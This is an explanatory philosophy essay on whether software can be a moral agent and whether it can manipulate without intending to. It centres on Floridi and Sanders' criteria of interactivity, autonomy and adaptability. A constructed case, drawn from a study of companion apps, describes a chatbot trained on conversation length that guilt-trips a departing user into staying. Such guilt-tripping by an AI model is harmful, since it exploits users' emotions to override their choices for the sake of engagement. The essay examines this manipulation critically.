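# Can software be a moral agent, and can it manipulate without intending to?

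## What is being asked when software is called an agent or a manipulator?

Ethicists and philosophers of computing ask whether the moral terms people use for one another also fit programs that act on people without a human choosing each step, such as recommendation feeds and chatbots. The agency question is whether a program can be a moral agent, an entity whose actions can be morally good or bad. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that it can, and that it needs no mental states to be one. The manipulation question is whether manipulating someone requires an intention to bring about some outcome, which software may lack.

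The farewell case is a constructed example. A company sells a companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend or partner in conversation. The company trains it on a score that rises with the length of each conversation. Nobody at the company writes a line about loneliness or asks for one. One evening a user types "goodnight", and the chatbot replies, "You're leaving already? I'll be alone." She feels guilty and stays for another twenty minutes. The next day she tells a friend that the software manipulated her.

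The opening line of the invented farewell case, "You're leaving already?", comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a study of apps such as Replika, Chai and Character.ai. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) give it as an example of a tactic they call premature exit guilt. Many such apps make money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they earn more when people use them for longer, and a goodbye signals that use is about to stop. On their description, a manipulative farewell plays on a specific emotion, comes after the user has signalled that she is leaving, and attempts to override her wish to go. A transcript is enough to check the emotion and the timing, but an attempt is ordinarily somebody's attempt, and the transcript does not show whose. De Freitas and colleagues hypothesize that firms embed the tactics, but in the farewell case no one did,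 at least not knowingly.

A chatbot can produce a line that nobody wrote because of how its language model is trained. A language model is a program containing a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers have it predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) in enormous quantities of text. After each prediction, a procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation more probable. The trained model continues a text much as people have continued similar texts, which can include producing a reproachful goodbye.

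In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, each reply gets a score, and training adjusts the weights so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score can come from a human rater, another program or, in the farewell case, how long the conversation lasts. If "Sleep well" tends to end a conversation within a minute and a reproach tends to keep it going for ten, training makes the reproach more likely, even though no one told the model to make users feel guilty.

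Social media feeds work on a similar loop. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) describes how the model that ranks posts receives a positive signal when a user stays longer or clicks more, and otherwise a negative one that changes its weights. The people who build such a system choose what it should maximise but not how it does so, and they may never find out how.

### Three readings of "the software manipulated her"

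On a tool reading, the user's sentence is loose talk about people. It means that somebody at the company manipulated her and used the chatbot to do it, as one might use a letter. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a blog post drawing on a philosophical paper about manipulative machines, treats this as the natural first thought but notes that machine learning systems often work in ways their makers never intended. The tool reading would plainly be right if a product manager had written an instruction to make departing users feel guilty, but no manager did that in the farewell case.

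A defender of the tool reading can answer that the company aimed at longer conversations and took no care over how it got them. Whether that is enough for manipulation depends on how much a manipulator has to intend, and on who "the company" is. Graff considers the firm, its members and the algorithm, and finds it doubtful that any of them had the intention. Philosophers disagree about whether a firm has intentions beyond those of its members. Each member may be able to say truthfully that she never intended the result. Ascribing the intention to the algorithm is even more controversial.

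The manipulator reading takes the sentence literally, to mean that the chatbot itself did the manipulating. The Cardiff University post concludes in favor of this reading. It drops the requirement of intention and counts a system as a manipulator if it behaves as it does partly because that behavior tends to bypass people's rational decision-making. According to the post, a firm that releases a potential manipulator still owes the public appropriate precautions, much as it would with any other hazard.

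The user may also have been subject to a manipulative influence without there being a manipulator. On this view, guilt moved her where a reason should have, and the message affected her just as it would have if a clinging friend had sent it, but nobody manipulated her. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes a similar option, on which technologies exert "manipulation-like" influences without manipulating in the full sense. Graff's position is also similar. He declines to settle whether the word "manipulation" applies and asks how the influence affects a user's ability to act for her own reasons.

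The choice between the manipulator reading and the no-manipulator reading may be more than a matter of wording. Suppose a song on the radio makes a listener feel guilty about not phoning her mother. Nobody would call the song a manipulator. The chatbot's line differs from the song in one way that could matter. Training made the line likely because similar lines had kept other users from leaving. Someone who thinks this history is enough for manipulation will accept the manipulator reading, unlike someone who thinks manipulation requires a mind.

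The choice of reading also decides what counts as evidence. To support the tool reading, an investigator would want internal memos and the instructions that staff gave the chatbot. For the manipulator reading, the training record matters more, since it could show why the chatbot became likely to give this reply rather than another. If there was influence without a manipulator, neither kind of evidence is strictly needed, and the investigator mainly has to find out what happened to the user.

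### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* opens by defining an agent as a being with the capacity to act. In the widest sense of "act", anything that causes a change is an agent, including acid when it acts on metal. Philosophers mostly want a narrower definition. Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* counts people and dogs as agents because they perform acts, but not trees, because growing leaves is not something a tree does.

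Computer scientists and engineers use the word "agent" more freely. A software agent is a program that takes input from its surroundings and acts on them over time without a human choosing each step. The companion chatbot and a spam filter both fit that description, so being an agent in this sense has no moral implications by itself.

A moral agent is an entity whose actions can be morally good or bad. Himma thinks such an entity must also be open to praise and blame, because for him moral agency means being answerable for one's behaviour under moral standards. It requires a capacity to choose freely and a grasp of right and wrong. He finds it reasonable to hold that both presuppose consciousness, since praise and punishment make sense only towards a being that can feel something like pride or shame. In their abstract, Floridi and Sanders distinguish an agent's morality from its responsibility.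 They allow for moral agents that have no free will, mental states or responsibility, subject to conditions on how the system interacts, changes and adapts. Part of the disagreement is about how to use the term "moral agent". Both sides could agree that a chatbot is the source of something bad and that scolding it is pointless, and still disagree about whether the term applies to it.

A moral patient is an entity that can be treated well or badly in a morally relevant sense. A newborn is the usual example of a patient that is not yet an agent. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, in its 2011 reprint, defines moral agents as whatever can in principle be the source of moral action, and moral patients as whatever can in principle receive it. In the farewell case, the user is clearly a patient, and the dispute is over whether the chatbot is an agent.

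The same text treats the idea of an agent that could never be a patient as hardly worth considering, because such an agent would have to be like Aristotle's God, which affects the world but cannot be affected by it. If that is right, anyone who calls the chatbot a moral agent must also accept that it is a moral patient. Floridi and Sanders accept this and say that artificial agents can be both. A reader who finds it absurd that anyone could wrong a chatbot therefore has a reason either to doubt that the chatbot is a moral agent or to reject the claim that moral agents must also be moral patients.

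### Intention, intentionality and action

Intention and intentionality are often confused in this debate. An intention is a state of aiming at an outcome, and it explains why an agent acts as it does. Intentionality is a technical term for being about something. Intentions, beliefs, fears and desires all have it. A belief that it is raining, for example, is about the weather but does not aim at any outcome.

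Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, retells an example from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe that separates intentionality from intention. A man goes round a shop filling his basket from a list, while a detective follows him and writes down what goes in. Both lists are about the same basket, so both have intentionality, but only the shopper's list expresses an intention. The difference shows when list and basket don't match, because the shopper then corrects the mistake by changing what is in the basket, while the detective changes his list.

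The distinction matters for software because evidence of intentionality is easy to mistake for evidence of intention. Suppose researchers found a pattern inside the chatbot that reliably tracked whether a user was about to leave. On a generous view, the pattern would be about her leaving, but so far it would resemble the detective's list. To show an intention, the researchers would need to find a state that works like the shopper's list, making the system change its behaviour until the world matches that state.

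Intention is also part of the dominant philosophical account of action, which goes back to Anscombe and the American philosopher Donald Davidson. On that account, a piece of behavior is an action only if it is intentional under some description. The standard example is a person who comes home, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar. She turned on the light intentionally but did not alert the burglar intentionally, since she had no idea he was there. Alerting him was still an action of hers, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". A hiccup is not an action, because it is not intentional under any description.

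The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the standard conception of action. It reserves the name "standard theory" for the further claim that an event is an intentional action when the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. Anscombe accepted the conception but not this causal claim. Another entry in the encyclopedia lists her among those who argue that action cannot be explained in terms of simpler parts.

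On this account, the chatbot acted in the farewell case only if its reply was intentional under some description, such as "making her feel guilty", "keeping the conversation going" or "answering her message". If the reply was intentional under none of them, it was an event in a machine, like the hiccup, and only the user and people at the company acted. If it was intentional only under the mildest description, "answering her message", then the chatbot did make the user feel guilty, but unintentionally, just as the woman with the light switch alerted the burglar.

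The test is demanding, and not everyone accepts that all agency has to pass it. The encyclopedia reports the objection that some simple organisms seem to be agents although they have no mental states that represent anything. It also gives the reply that the standard theory covers one central kind of agency and leaves room for a more minimal kind. This reply only partly helps Floridi and Sanders, because it would allow for agents without minds but wouldn't show that such agents can be moral agents.

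### Why the two questions come apart

Whether software is a moral agent depends on what kind of thing it is, while whether it manipulates depends on what must be true of an influence for it to count as manipulation. Showing that software has no mind would therefore not necessarily settle both questions.

Some ordinary verbs have a mental element, a state of mind that must be present for the act to count. "Lie" has one and "mislead" does not, which is why a person can mislead someone by honest mistake but cannot lie that way. The manipulation question is in effect whether "manipulate" also has a mental element, and no theory of moral agency answers it.

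Cases without software support the same conclusion. Graff imagines Brandon, who invites his friend Alice to a concert without knowing that she is anxious and insecure after an evening of looking at other people's party photographs. She accepts while in a poor state to make decisions. Brandon is a full moral agent, and his message worked through her insecurity, but hardly anyone would say he manipulated her. Small children are the opposite case. According to the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, they sometimes behave in ways that seem manipulative while they are too young for the complicated intentions that some theories require. Few people would hold a three-year-old fully responsible for such behavior.

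So there are four combinations of answers. The table shows what each implies for the farewell case, assuming the chatbot has no mind and intends nothing.

| | Manipulation requires an intention | Manipulation requires no intention |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral agency requires a mind** | The chatbot is neither a moral agent nor a manipulator; any manipulator is a person who used it. | The chatbot can manipulate her, but its manipulating is not a wrong that it commits. |
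| **Moral agency requires no mind** | The chatbot can do her a moral evil, but the evil is not manipulation. | The chatbot can be both a moral agent and a manipulator. |

Himma belongs in the upper row, and Floridi and Sanders in the lower. The left-hand column has long had more writers in it. Graff notes that most writers on online influence have adopted the idea from earlier theories that some mental state or attitude lies behind manipulation. The right-hand column contains the Cardiff post on machines and a companion piece, Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, which holds that much online influence is neither accidental nor intentional, because it has a function.

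People tend to overlook the two mixed positions, which treat the user's complaint in opposite ways. Someone who thinks moral agency requires a mind but manipulation doesn't require an intention can tell her that her sentence was literally true, but that she should still take her complaint to the company because the chatbot can't be held to a moral standard. Someone who thinks manipulation requires an intention but moral agency doesn't require a mind must tell her that the chatbot did something bad to her, but that her sentence was false because what it did wasn't manipulation.

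All four entries would need to be reconsidered if the chatbot did intend something. An intention to keep her talking by making her feel guilty could make it a manipulator even under strict definitions of manipulation. That intention alone would not make it a moral agent in Himma's sense, which requires consciousness, and whether a system could have intentions without being conscious is a separate dispute.

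## Can a system without a mind be a moral agent?

Floridi and Sanders came to their "yes" through a problem with how philosophers classify evil. Traditionally, moral evil, such as torture, comes from people who are responsible for it, and natural evil, such as an earthquake, comes from anything else. In *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* (2001), Floridi and Sanders argued that some harms fit neither class. In one of their examples, a computerised monitor restarts during surgery because its software clashes with other programs, and the patient is in more danger until it is running again. This harm is hard to classify because nature did not cause it and it may be hard to find a person who did.

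Floridi and Sanders call such harms artificial evil. One objection is that artificial evil is just moral evil carried out through machines that people built. Floridi and Sanders accept this for traffic and pollution, which depend directly on what people do, but not for programs that regulate themselves, such as software viruses. They compare these programs to children and pets. Parents may share some of the blame for what their children do but do not normally take all of it, and pets can do great harm without being morally responsible for it.

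The 2001 paper defines an agent as any system that is part of an environment and initiates a change in it, affects it or exerts power over it. A flood is an agent by this definition. An autonomous agent also has some control over its own states and acts in pursuit of its own goals. The 2004 criteria leave out goals. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a classification of current AI systems, contrasts them on this point with a notion of minimal agency that explicitly includes goal-directed behaviour. Leaving out goals makes the argument bolder, because a goal looks a little like an intention.

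Floridi's book *The Ethics of Information* (2013) sets out the argument in full. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Whether something is an agent depends on the level at which one describes it.
2. The right level for questions about moral agency is one at which ordinary human beings count as agents.
3. A level that records only interactivity, autonomy and adaptability meets this condition, and some programs count as agents there too.
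4. An agent is a moral agent if and only if it is capable of an action that can cause moral good or evil.
5. Some of those programs are capable of such actions.
6. So some programs are moral agents.

None of the argument's steps is about a mind. The argument depends mostly on steps 1 and 3, because anyone who accepts them will find it hard to deny that a program can cause harm.

### Levels of abstraction

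Floridi begins by giving up on an outright definition of "agent". Philosophers have tried to define agents the way chemists define a compound, by listing properties that all samples have and nothing else has, but repeated attempts have not produced agreement. Floridi thinks this is because every definition presupposes some way of describing things, which people notice only when they do not share it. He takes Alan Turing's treatment of intelligence as his model. Turing chose a setting, a typed conversation, and stated what a machine would have to do in it, without defining intelligence. Floridi calls this an effective characterisation. He uses it to specify what counts as an agent at a declared level of description, without claiming to establish what an agent is in itself.

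Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, make the notion of a level exact. They start from an observable, which is a variable with a fixed set of possible values, together with a statement of what feature of the system it stands for. For a traffic light in Rome, the observable could be colour, with the values red, amber and green. In Oxford it would need a fourth value, because the lights there show red and amber together for part of the cycle. Someone building a traffic light would want wavelength instead, which can be any positive number within certain bands. A level of abstraction is then a finite, non-empty set of observables:

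L = {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ}

A model also needs a rule for which combinations of values can occur. For example, each of the four lights at a working crossroads can be green, but they are never all green at once.

Which observables to include depends on the purpose. A wine taster wants to know about acidity and tannin, while a buyer wants to know the price, vintage and supplier. Neither is wrong about the wine, but a buyer who used only the taster's observables couldn't place an order, so some levels are better than others for a given job. This is Floridi's answer to the worry that anything could count as an agent if described suitably. People choose a level for a reason, which they must be able to defend.

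A level of abstraction with too little information can make a system look less predictable than it is. Floridi and Sanders imagine someone watching chess who can see which pieces are in each column but not where in the column they are. A rook moving up its column seems to stand still. Whether a move captures a piece appears to be a matter of chance, although chess involves no chance.

### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

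In the book, Floridi first describes a human being at a level that includes only what the 2001 definition mentions. She is a system in an environment and has effects on it. At that level she is no different from an earthquake. Floridi thinks an earthquake can hardly count as an agent, so he concludes that the level leaves out too much, and he adds three criteria.

These three properties can be stated in terms of a system's state *s*, its external input *x* and the rule *T* that produces its next state, so that *s′ = T(s, x)*. The system is interactive if *x* can change *s* and the system can change its environment. It is autonomous if *s* can change in ways that are not direct responses to *x*. It is adaptable if its interactions can change *T*.

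The abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* defines autonomy slightly differently, as the ability to change state without a stimulus. By that definition, a chatbot that does nothing until a user writes to it does not seem to be autonomous. The book's definition might still include it, because one could argue that a reply is not a "direct" response if the message does not determine what the reply will be.

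To show what each criterion adds, Floridi asks what an observer could tell from thirty seconds of ordinary video. These are most of his verdicts:

| What the camera films | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No |
| Pendulum | No | Yes | No |
| Solar system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Postbox | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human being | Yes | Yes | Yes |

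Only the human being is classified as an agent. The pendulum keeps moving with nothing visibly pushing it, but it does not respond to anything. The thermostat responds to the room and alters it, but does nothing unprompted. Some of the other classifications are puzzling. For example, it is hard to see how half a minute of film could show the solar system adapting. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Floridi describes a hospital thermostat that is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable, which is possible only if he is using a different level of abstraction there.

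The verdicts depend on what the camera records and for how long. A rock filmed for long enough would erode, so it would count as interactive. Floridi and Sanders say that a pendulum becomes adaptive once the level of abstraction includes air resistance, and interactive once it also includes the whistling sound the pendulum makes. They give no reason why the pendulum would not still be autonomous at that level. If it is, it meets all three criteria and is an agent, though they do not draw this conclusion. Floridi's criteria, as he states them, seem too loose to guarantee his claim in the book that most things are not agents at any level.

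### MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes

The book's main example is MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Donald Michie, a British computer scientist, described it in 1961. MENACE plays O and moves first. It consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position in which O might have to move, counting mirror images and rotations as the same position. Each box contains coloured beads, and each colour stands for a move. To play, someone finds the box for the current position, takes out a bead at random and makes the move it stands for.

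The learning happens after the game. If MENACE lost, the operator removes the bead that was played from each box used in that game. If it drew, the operator puts the bead back with one more of the same colour, and if it won, with three more.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the box for the empty board holds four beads for each of the three possible openings (centre, corner and side), twelve in all. The chance of opening in the centre is 4 in 12, or 33 per cent. After one game that began in the centre, the chance is:

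- 3 in 11, or 27 per cent, if MENACE lost;
- 5 in 13, or 38 per cent, if it drew;
- 7 in 15, or 47 per cent, if it won.

Nobody gives MENACE any information about strategy, but over many games the moves that lead to defeat disappear from the boxes. Floridi says that MENACE eventually becomes unable to lose.

Floridi considers at three levels whether MENACE is an agent. Someone who watches a single game sees MENACE respond to its opponent in ways that the opponent's moves do not determine, so it is interactive and autonomous. But one game cannot show whether MENACE learns, so at this level it is not adaptable and therefore not an agent. Someone who watches a tournament sees MENACE play differently over time. Its rule for choosing moves seems to change, so at this level it is also adaptable, which makes it an agent.

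Someone who can also look inside the boxes and read the operating instructions sees that the chance of each move is the number of beads of its colour divided by the number of beads in the box. That rule is the same in the last game as in the first. Only the number of beads has changed, and at this level the beads are part of the machine's state. The apparent change in *T* was therefore a change in *s*, so at this level MENACE is not adaptable and does not count as an agent.

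Floridi's general principle is that a program is not adaptable if an observer can see that its rule follows from its state. This fits badly with what he says when he introduces adaptability, which is that if a system's rules are stored in its state and an observer can see them there, adaptability may follow from the other two criteria. By that earlier remark, opening the boxes should have confirmed that MENACE was adaptable. Whether MENACE counts as adaptable depends entirely on where one draws the line between a system's state and its rule, and programmers can often draw it in more than one place.

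The same three levels apply to the companion chatbot in the farewell case. On the evening she says goodnight, the user is like someone watching a single game, because she can see the chatbot respond but can't see training change how it responds. If the company keeps training the chatbot on new conversations, someone who followed it for several months would see reproachful goodbyes become more common, and at that level the chatbot would be an agent. An engineer with access to the weights and the training procedure would see a fixed procedure adjusting numbers, like the one that adjusts the beads. So on Floridi's account, the chatbot may be an agent only at a level between that of the person it affected and that of the people who built it.

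Floridi argues for the level in between on the grounds that users of modern software usually can't read its code, so a level that hides the code is the appropriate one for them. This explains why users treat programs as agents, but it seems a weak basis for a moral conclusion. By this reasoning, the chatbot would lose its agency for the public as soon as the company published its code, even though it would keep saying exactly the same things.

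His better argument is that if explaining behaviour at a lower level showed that there was no moral agent, a sufficiently advanced neuroscience might one day show that human beings are not moral agents either. Most people would not accept that, so they should not accept that being able to read a program's code shows that the program is not a moral agent. The argument works against anyone who dismisses software on the ground that it is "only following rules". But it shows only that a lower-level explanation doesn't automatically rule out moral agency. It gives no reason to think that interactivity, autonomy and adaptability are what make human beings moral agents.

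Other theorists reject the observer's role altogether. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) reports what it calls the most widely used formulation of agency. Under this formulation, an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings rather than have an observer draw its boundaries, have norms that arise from its own conditions of existence, and actively regulate its exchanges with the environment. A bacterium arguably does all this, but MENACE doesn't do it at any level, because an observer decides that the matchboxes belong to the machine and the table under them does not.

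### From agents to moral agents: H and W

Floridi moves from agents in general to moral agents by adding a principle about actions. An action is morally qualifiable, meaning open to moral assessment, if and only if it can cause moral good or evil. An agent is a moral agent if and only if it is capable of such an action. The principle leaves open whether actions should be assessed by their outcomes or by the agent's intentions.

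In the book, Floridi explains good and evil through his own theory of value. An action is evil if it increases "metaphysical entropy", by which he means the destruction or impoverishment of anything that exists, considered as information. The 2004 abstract mentions good and evil but not entropy, and the argument for moral agency doesn't seem to depend on his theory of value. Someone who thinks that evil consists in suffering, or in violating rights, can use the same principle and will agree with Floridi about most cases.

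He then describes a hospital in which two entities, H and W, look after a patient. An observer watches them through a security camera and has access to everything relevant to the three criteria. H and W record facts about the patient's health and respond to them. They make some decisions on their own, such as what the room temperature should be. They also revise their procedures based on which treatments have worked before. Then H kills the patient and W cures her.

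Both actions are morally qualifiable, and H and W are both agents, so both are moral agents. Floridi then reveals that one is a human being and the other is a program. He says that readers who can't tell which is which should agree that some programs are moral agents.

The case is a variation on Turing's test and has the same limits. It shows only that H and W do not differ in any way the camera records, and the camera may miss something that matters. Himma, who thinks that moral agency presupposes consciousness, would say that consciousness does not appear in what Floridi's camera records, so the two could look the same even if only one were conscious. Floridi replies that the objector has to say what is missing and why it matters. He considers the likely candidates, from goals to responsibility, and rejects them all.

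An earthquake can also kill a patient, but Floridi does not count it as a moral agent, only because it fails the three criteria for being an agent. On this account, those criteria alone distinguish a wrongdoer from a disaster. They may be too permissive to do so reliably, given what they seem to allow in the case of the pendulum.

Another of Floridi's examples, SmartPaint, is a harder case for the three criteria. SmartPaint is a coating that changes its electrical properties when the structure under it vibrates in ways that may lead to fractures. Floridi counts the paint as an agent when it is described at a level that includes those properties and the data from the structure, but not the mechanism that connects them. If the paint on a bridge fails to register a dangerous vibration, people may die, so it seems to follow that the paint is a moral agent. Floridi discusses the paint only as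 an example of an agent, but he might accept this conclusion, since he says that calling something a moral agent does not imply that anyone should blame it. Readers who can't accept it have a reason to doubt either the three criteria or the step from "agent" to "moral agent".

Floridi welcomes the extension of moral agency to organisations. A company interacts with its staff and with other firms, makes decisions internally and changes its strategies, so it meets the criteria at a suitable level of abstraction. He complains that ethicists who already treated companies as moral agents did so only because companies are made up of people. On his view, the companion chatbot and the company that sells it can both be moral agents on the same grounds.

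### Measuring good and evil with a threshold

Knowing that something is a moral agent doesn't tell anyone whether it is a good one. For this Floridi uses a threshold function, which takes the values of all the observables at a level and returns a single value. People also agree on a tolerance, *ε*. The agent is morally good at that level if, at every time *t*,

f(o₁(t), …, oₙ(t)) ≤ ε.

For a hospital thermostat that monitors patients, the function could be the distance between how well the patients are and how well they should be. For a mail filter, Floridi suggests the percentage of messages it handles wrongly. This is *f = (b + p)/n*, where *b* is the number of wanted messages blocked, *p* is the number of junk messages let through and *n* is the total number of messages.

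Suppose a filter with a tolerance of 2 per cent receives 1,000 messages a week (the figures are again invented). In the first week it blocks 4 wanted messages and lets through 11 pieces of junk. Its error rate is 1.5 per cent, so it is morally good. In the second week it blocks 20 wanted messages and lets through 5 pieces of junk, and its error rate of 2.5 per cent crosses the threshold. But if the user checks only every two weeks, she finds 40 errors in 2,000 messages, which is exactly 2 per cent, and the filter counts as morally good for the whole period.

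The formula also treats all errors alike. A filter that hides 15 job offers gets the same score as one that lets through 15 advertisements for watches. A user who cares about the difference could count each blocked message ten times, but then she would need a new tolerance. Floridi says that human beings set the tolerance by ethical judgement. The example suggests that they also have to decide what to count, how much each error matters and over what period to measure. The function gives a clear result only after people have done most of the moral thinking.

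The wording of the verdict differs between the two texts. According to the 2004 abstract, an agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and morally evil if even one violates it. In the summary of his chapter in the book, Floridi says that an agent is evil *insofar as* its actions violate the threshold, which allows for degrees. In the book, he also distinguishes one bad action from a bad agent. Each time the filter misfiles a message, it performs a morally bad action, but because the filter keeps learning, Floridi finds it more realistic to judge the filter itself by its error rate.

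Even MENACE can have a threshold, though Floridi admits that this takes "a little contrivance". He imagines a company selling a computer game with something like MENACE as the opponent. Customers expect a real contest, so the software behaves unethically if it still loses after a reasonable number of practice games. The matchbox and commercial versions could play identically, but only the commercial one would be open to moral criticism, because people depend on it for something they value.

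For the chatbot, one possible function is the percentage of goodbyes that it answers with a reproach. If it does this 300 times in 10,000, the value is 3 per cent. A company that tolerated 5 per cent could call its product morally good, while a critic who tolerated none could call it evil on the evidence of one transcript. They disagree about how many reproaches are tolerable, and calculating the percentage doesn't settle who is right.

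### Agency without intelligence

Floridi returned to the subject in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), after large language models came into wide use. He finds it only partly helpful to compare the models to parrots, because they restructure the texts they learned from and produce new ones. But he denies that they understand any of these texts. His evidence includes a model's foolish answer when asked to name the only daughter of Laura's mother. He adds that such errors do not last long because the models keep learning, which makes the errors poor evidence of a permanent lack of understanding.

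Floridi's main thesis does not depend on such errors. He says, in a passage quoted by van Lier, a philosopher at Konstanz, that people have separated the ability to act "from the need to be intelligent, understand, reflect, consider or grasp anything". Striano discusses the same thesis in *Can artificial agents act?* and remarks that whether intelligence requires understanding or only the ability to solve problems probably depends on how one defines it. If solving problems is enough, the systems are intelligent, and the thesis becomes a claim about understanding alone.

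According to *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), a study of how criminologists might approach AI agents, Floridi proposed the terms Artificial Agency and Artificial Social Agency in 2025 for this form of agency, which he distinguished from the purposefulness of living things, the determinism of mechanisms and the intentionality of human beings. Artificial Social Agency concerns systems that influence one another, which a description of a single program would miss. Floridi's thesis, according to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, is that AI systems solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. He suggests asking what kind of agency they have instead of whether they really think.

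Much of this continues the earlier work, and *A Criminology of Machines* places it in the same tradition as the three criteria of 2004. But two things have changed. In 2004, Floridi and Sanders saw an advantage in avoiding the question of whether artificial agents have mental states. By 2013 Floridi was describing artificial agents as not cognitively intelligent, and in the later statements their lack of understanding and intention is part of the thesis. Floridi's later work also emphasises that human and artificial agency differ, whereas in the hospital example H and W were alike because they met the same three criteria.

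The later thesis is easier to accept because it is mainly about agency. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* places the real controversy in the step from saying that a system has agency to saying that its agency is moral or legal.

Floridi's later thesis is also stronger than the earlier one. The 2004 argument did not depend on whether the chatbot had an intention. But if AI systems act without any intention, as the later thesis holds, then the chatbot had none when it told the user that it would be alone.

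## Do the objections to mindless moral agency succeed?

Floridi calls his position "mindless morality." On this view, interactivity, autonomy and adaptability are enough for moral agency, so some programs are moral agents. He expects readers to object that no program is a moral agent and that the three criteria must therefore leave something out. He considers four suggestions about what is missing: goals, intentional states, freedom and responsibility.

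### Goals, intentional states and freedom

The objection that software lacks goals is the easiest for Floridi to answer. An observer could add goal-directed behaviour to her criteria, and both the human and the program in the hospital example would pass, since programs can pursue goals and even revise them. Floridi leaves goals out so that the criteria also fit groups and institutions, where harm can come from many small interactions that nobody directs. His reply works if a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends towards. In that sense, the chatbot in the farewell case has the goal of making conversations longer. A critic who objects that the chatbot doesn't *want* longer conversations is asking for an intentional state.

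According to the objection about intentional states, a moral agent has to mean what it does, want to do it and know that it is doing it. Floridi answers that nobody can look into another agent's mind, so anyone who judges agents by their intentional states is guessing about their psychology. He prefers to say that agents are moral if they play the "moral game". Whether they mean to play it matters only when someone later asks whether they are responsible.

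Floridi's answer is too weak. Intentions are hard to observe, but people infer them all the time from what others say, do and stand to gain. Floridi needs such inferences himself, because he holds that responsibility requires the right intentional states. If an observer can establish intentions when assigning responsibility, the difficulty of seeing them is no reason to ignore them when deciding whether something is a moral agent.

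Floridi also appeals to consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. Even if human beings were zombies with no feelings, knowledge or intentions, he says, a consequentialist would still count them as moral agents, because they would still increase or reduce well-being. Johnson gives a reason to doubt this in *Computer systems* (2006). Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, urge people to choose by a utilitarian principle and favour rewards and punishments that encourage some choices over others, so she points out that they assume people can choose. A consequentialist can call a zombie's effects bad, as she can call a drought bad, without thinking that the zombie did wrong. So this objection survives Floridi's replies, although they show that people can assess an agent's effects without knowing its mind.

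Floridi says that artificial agents are already free in the only sense that matters, because they are non-deterministic and could have acted differently had they chosen differently. He adds that they could have chosen differently because they are interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptive. He dismisses the wider debate about determinism as endless and pointless.

One problem is that whether a system looks non-deterministic can depend on the level of abstraction. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so the same "goodnight" can get different replies. An engineer who records the random numbers and feeds them back in can, in principle, get the same reply every time. Another problem is that a random outcome is not a choice. Someone who rolls a die to decide whether to hurt a stranger is responsible for the result because she chose to decide that way, whereas the chatbot did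 not choose to use random numbers. Floridi also assumes that the system chooses when he writes "had they chosen differently", which his critics deny. His reply establishes only a very minimal kind of freedom, and whether that is enough depends on what moral agency is supposed to make possible.

### Accountability and responsibility

Floridi thinks that only the objection about responsibility has real strength, and he agrees that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program. He distinguishes two versions of the objection. The first is that it can be unfair to blame an agent that lacked information or had no alternative. He sets this aside because his criteria ensure that the agents he has in mind have enough information and alternatives. The second, which he considers serious, is that blaming a program makes no sense at all, and that an entity is a moral agent only if someone could,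 in principle, put it on trial.

Floridi replies by separating accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an act if it is the source of the act and the act can be morally assessed. It is also responsible, and so deserves praise or blame, only if it has the right intentional states. Finding out who or what did something evil is therefore different from deciding whether to blame the culprit. He thinks the objector commits a "juridical fallacy" by assuming that all talk of what should and should not happen is about blame.

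Floridi supports this with three examples. Parents correct the behaviour of children who are too young to be responsible for it, so they must already regard the children as sources of good and bad actions. A search-and-rescue dog helps to save missing people. The dog treats the search as a game, and nobody thinks it is morally responsible, but Floridi says people rightly identify it as the source of a morally good action. Finally, Oedipus tried not to kill his father and did not mean to marry his mother. He is not responsible for these evils, but Floridi says he remains their only source, and that this tension is part of what makes the story a tragedy.

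The argument depends mostly on the example of the dog. Oedipus was an adult who could deserve blame for other things he did, so his case shows only that a moral agent can lack responsibility for one particular act. The objection was about entities that could never be responsible for anything. Floridi admits that someone might treat children as an exception because they will become responsible later.

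A critic can say, without calling the dog a moral agent, that it did something that turned out well for the missing person and that its trainers deserve the moral credit. Rescuers also find buried avalanche victims by following the signal from a transmitter they wear. The transmitter helps to save a life, but nobody thinks it performed a good action. Floridi can answer that, unlike the dog, the transmitter doesn't learn or do anything unprompted. This answer relies on the three criteria, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts them. Many people will feel that the dog differs from the transmitter for another reason, which is that it has a mind of some kind.

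Floridi is not entirely consistent about the distinction between accountability and responsibility. He says nobody can be responsible for something without being accountable for it. But he also says that parents may be responsible for how their adult son behaves although they are certainly not accountable. In his example, they might be bitterly blamed if the son became a serial killer, but they would not go to prison. Here "accountable" seems to mean liable to punishment, which is close to the opposite of how he uses the word for machines.

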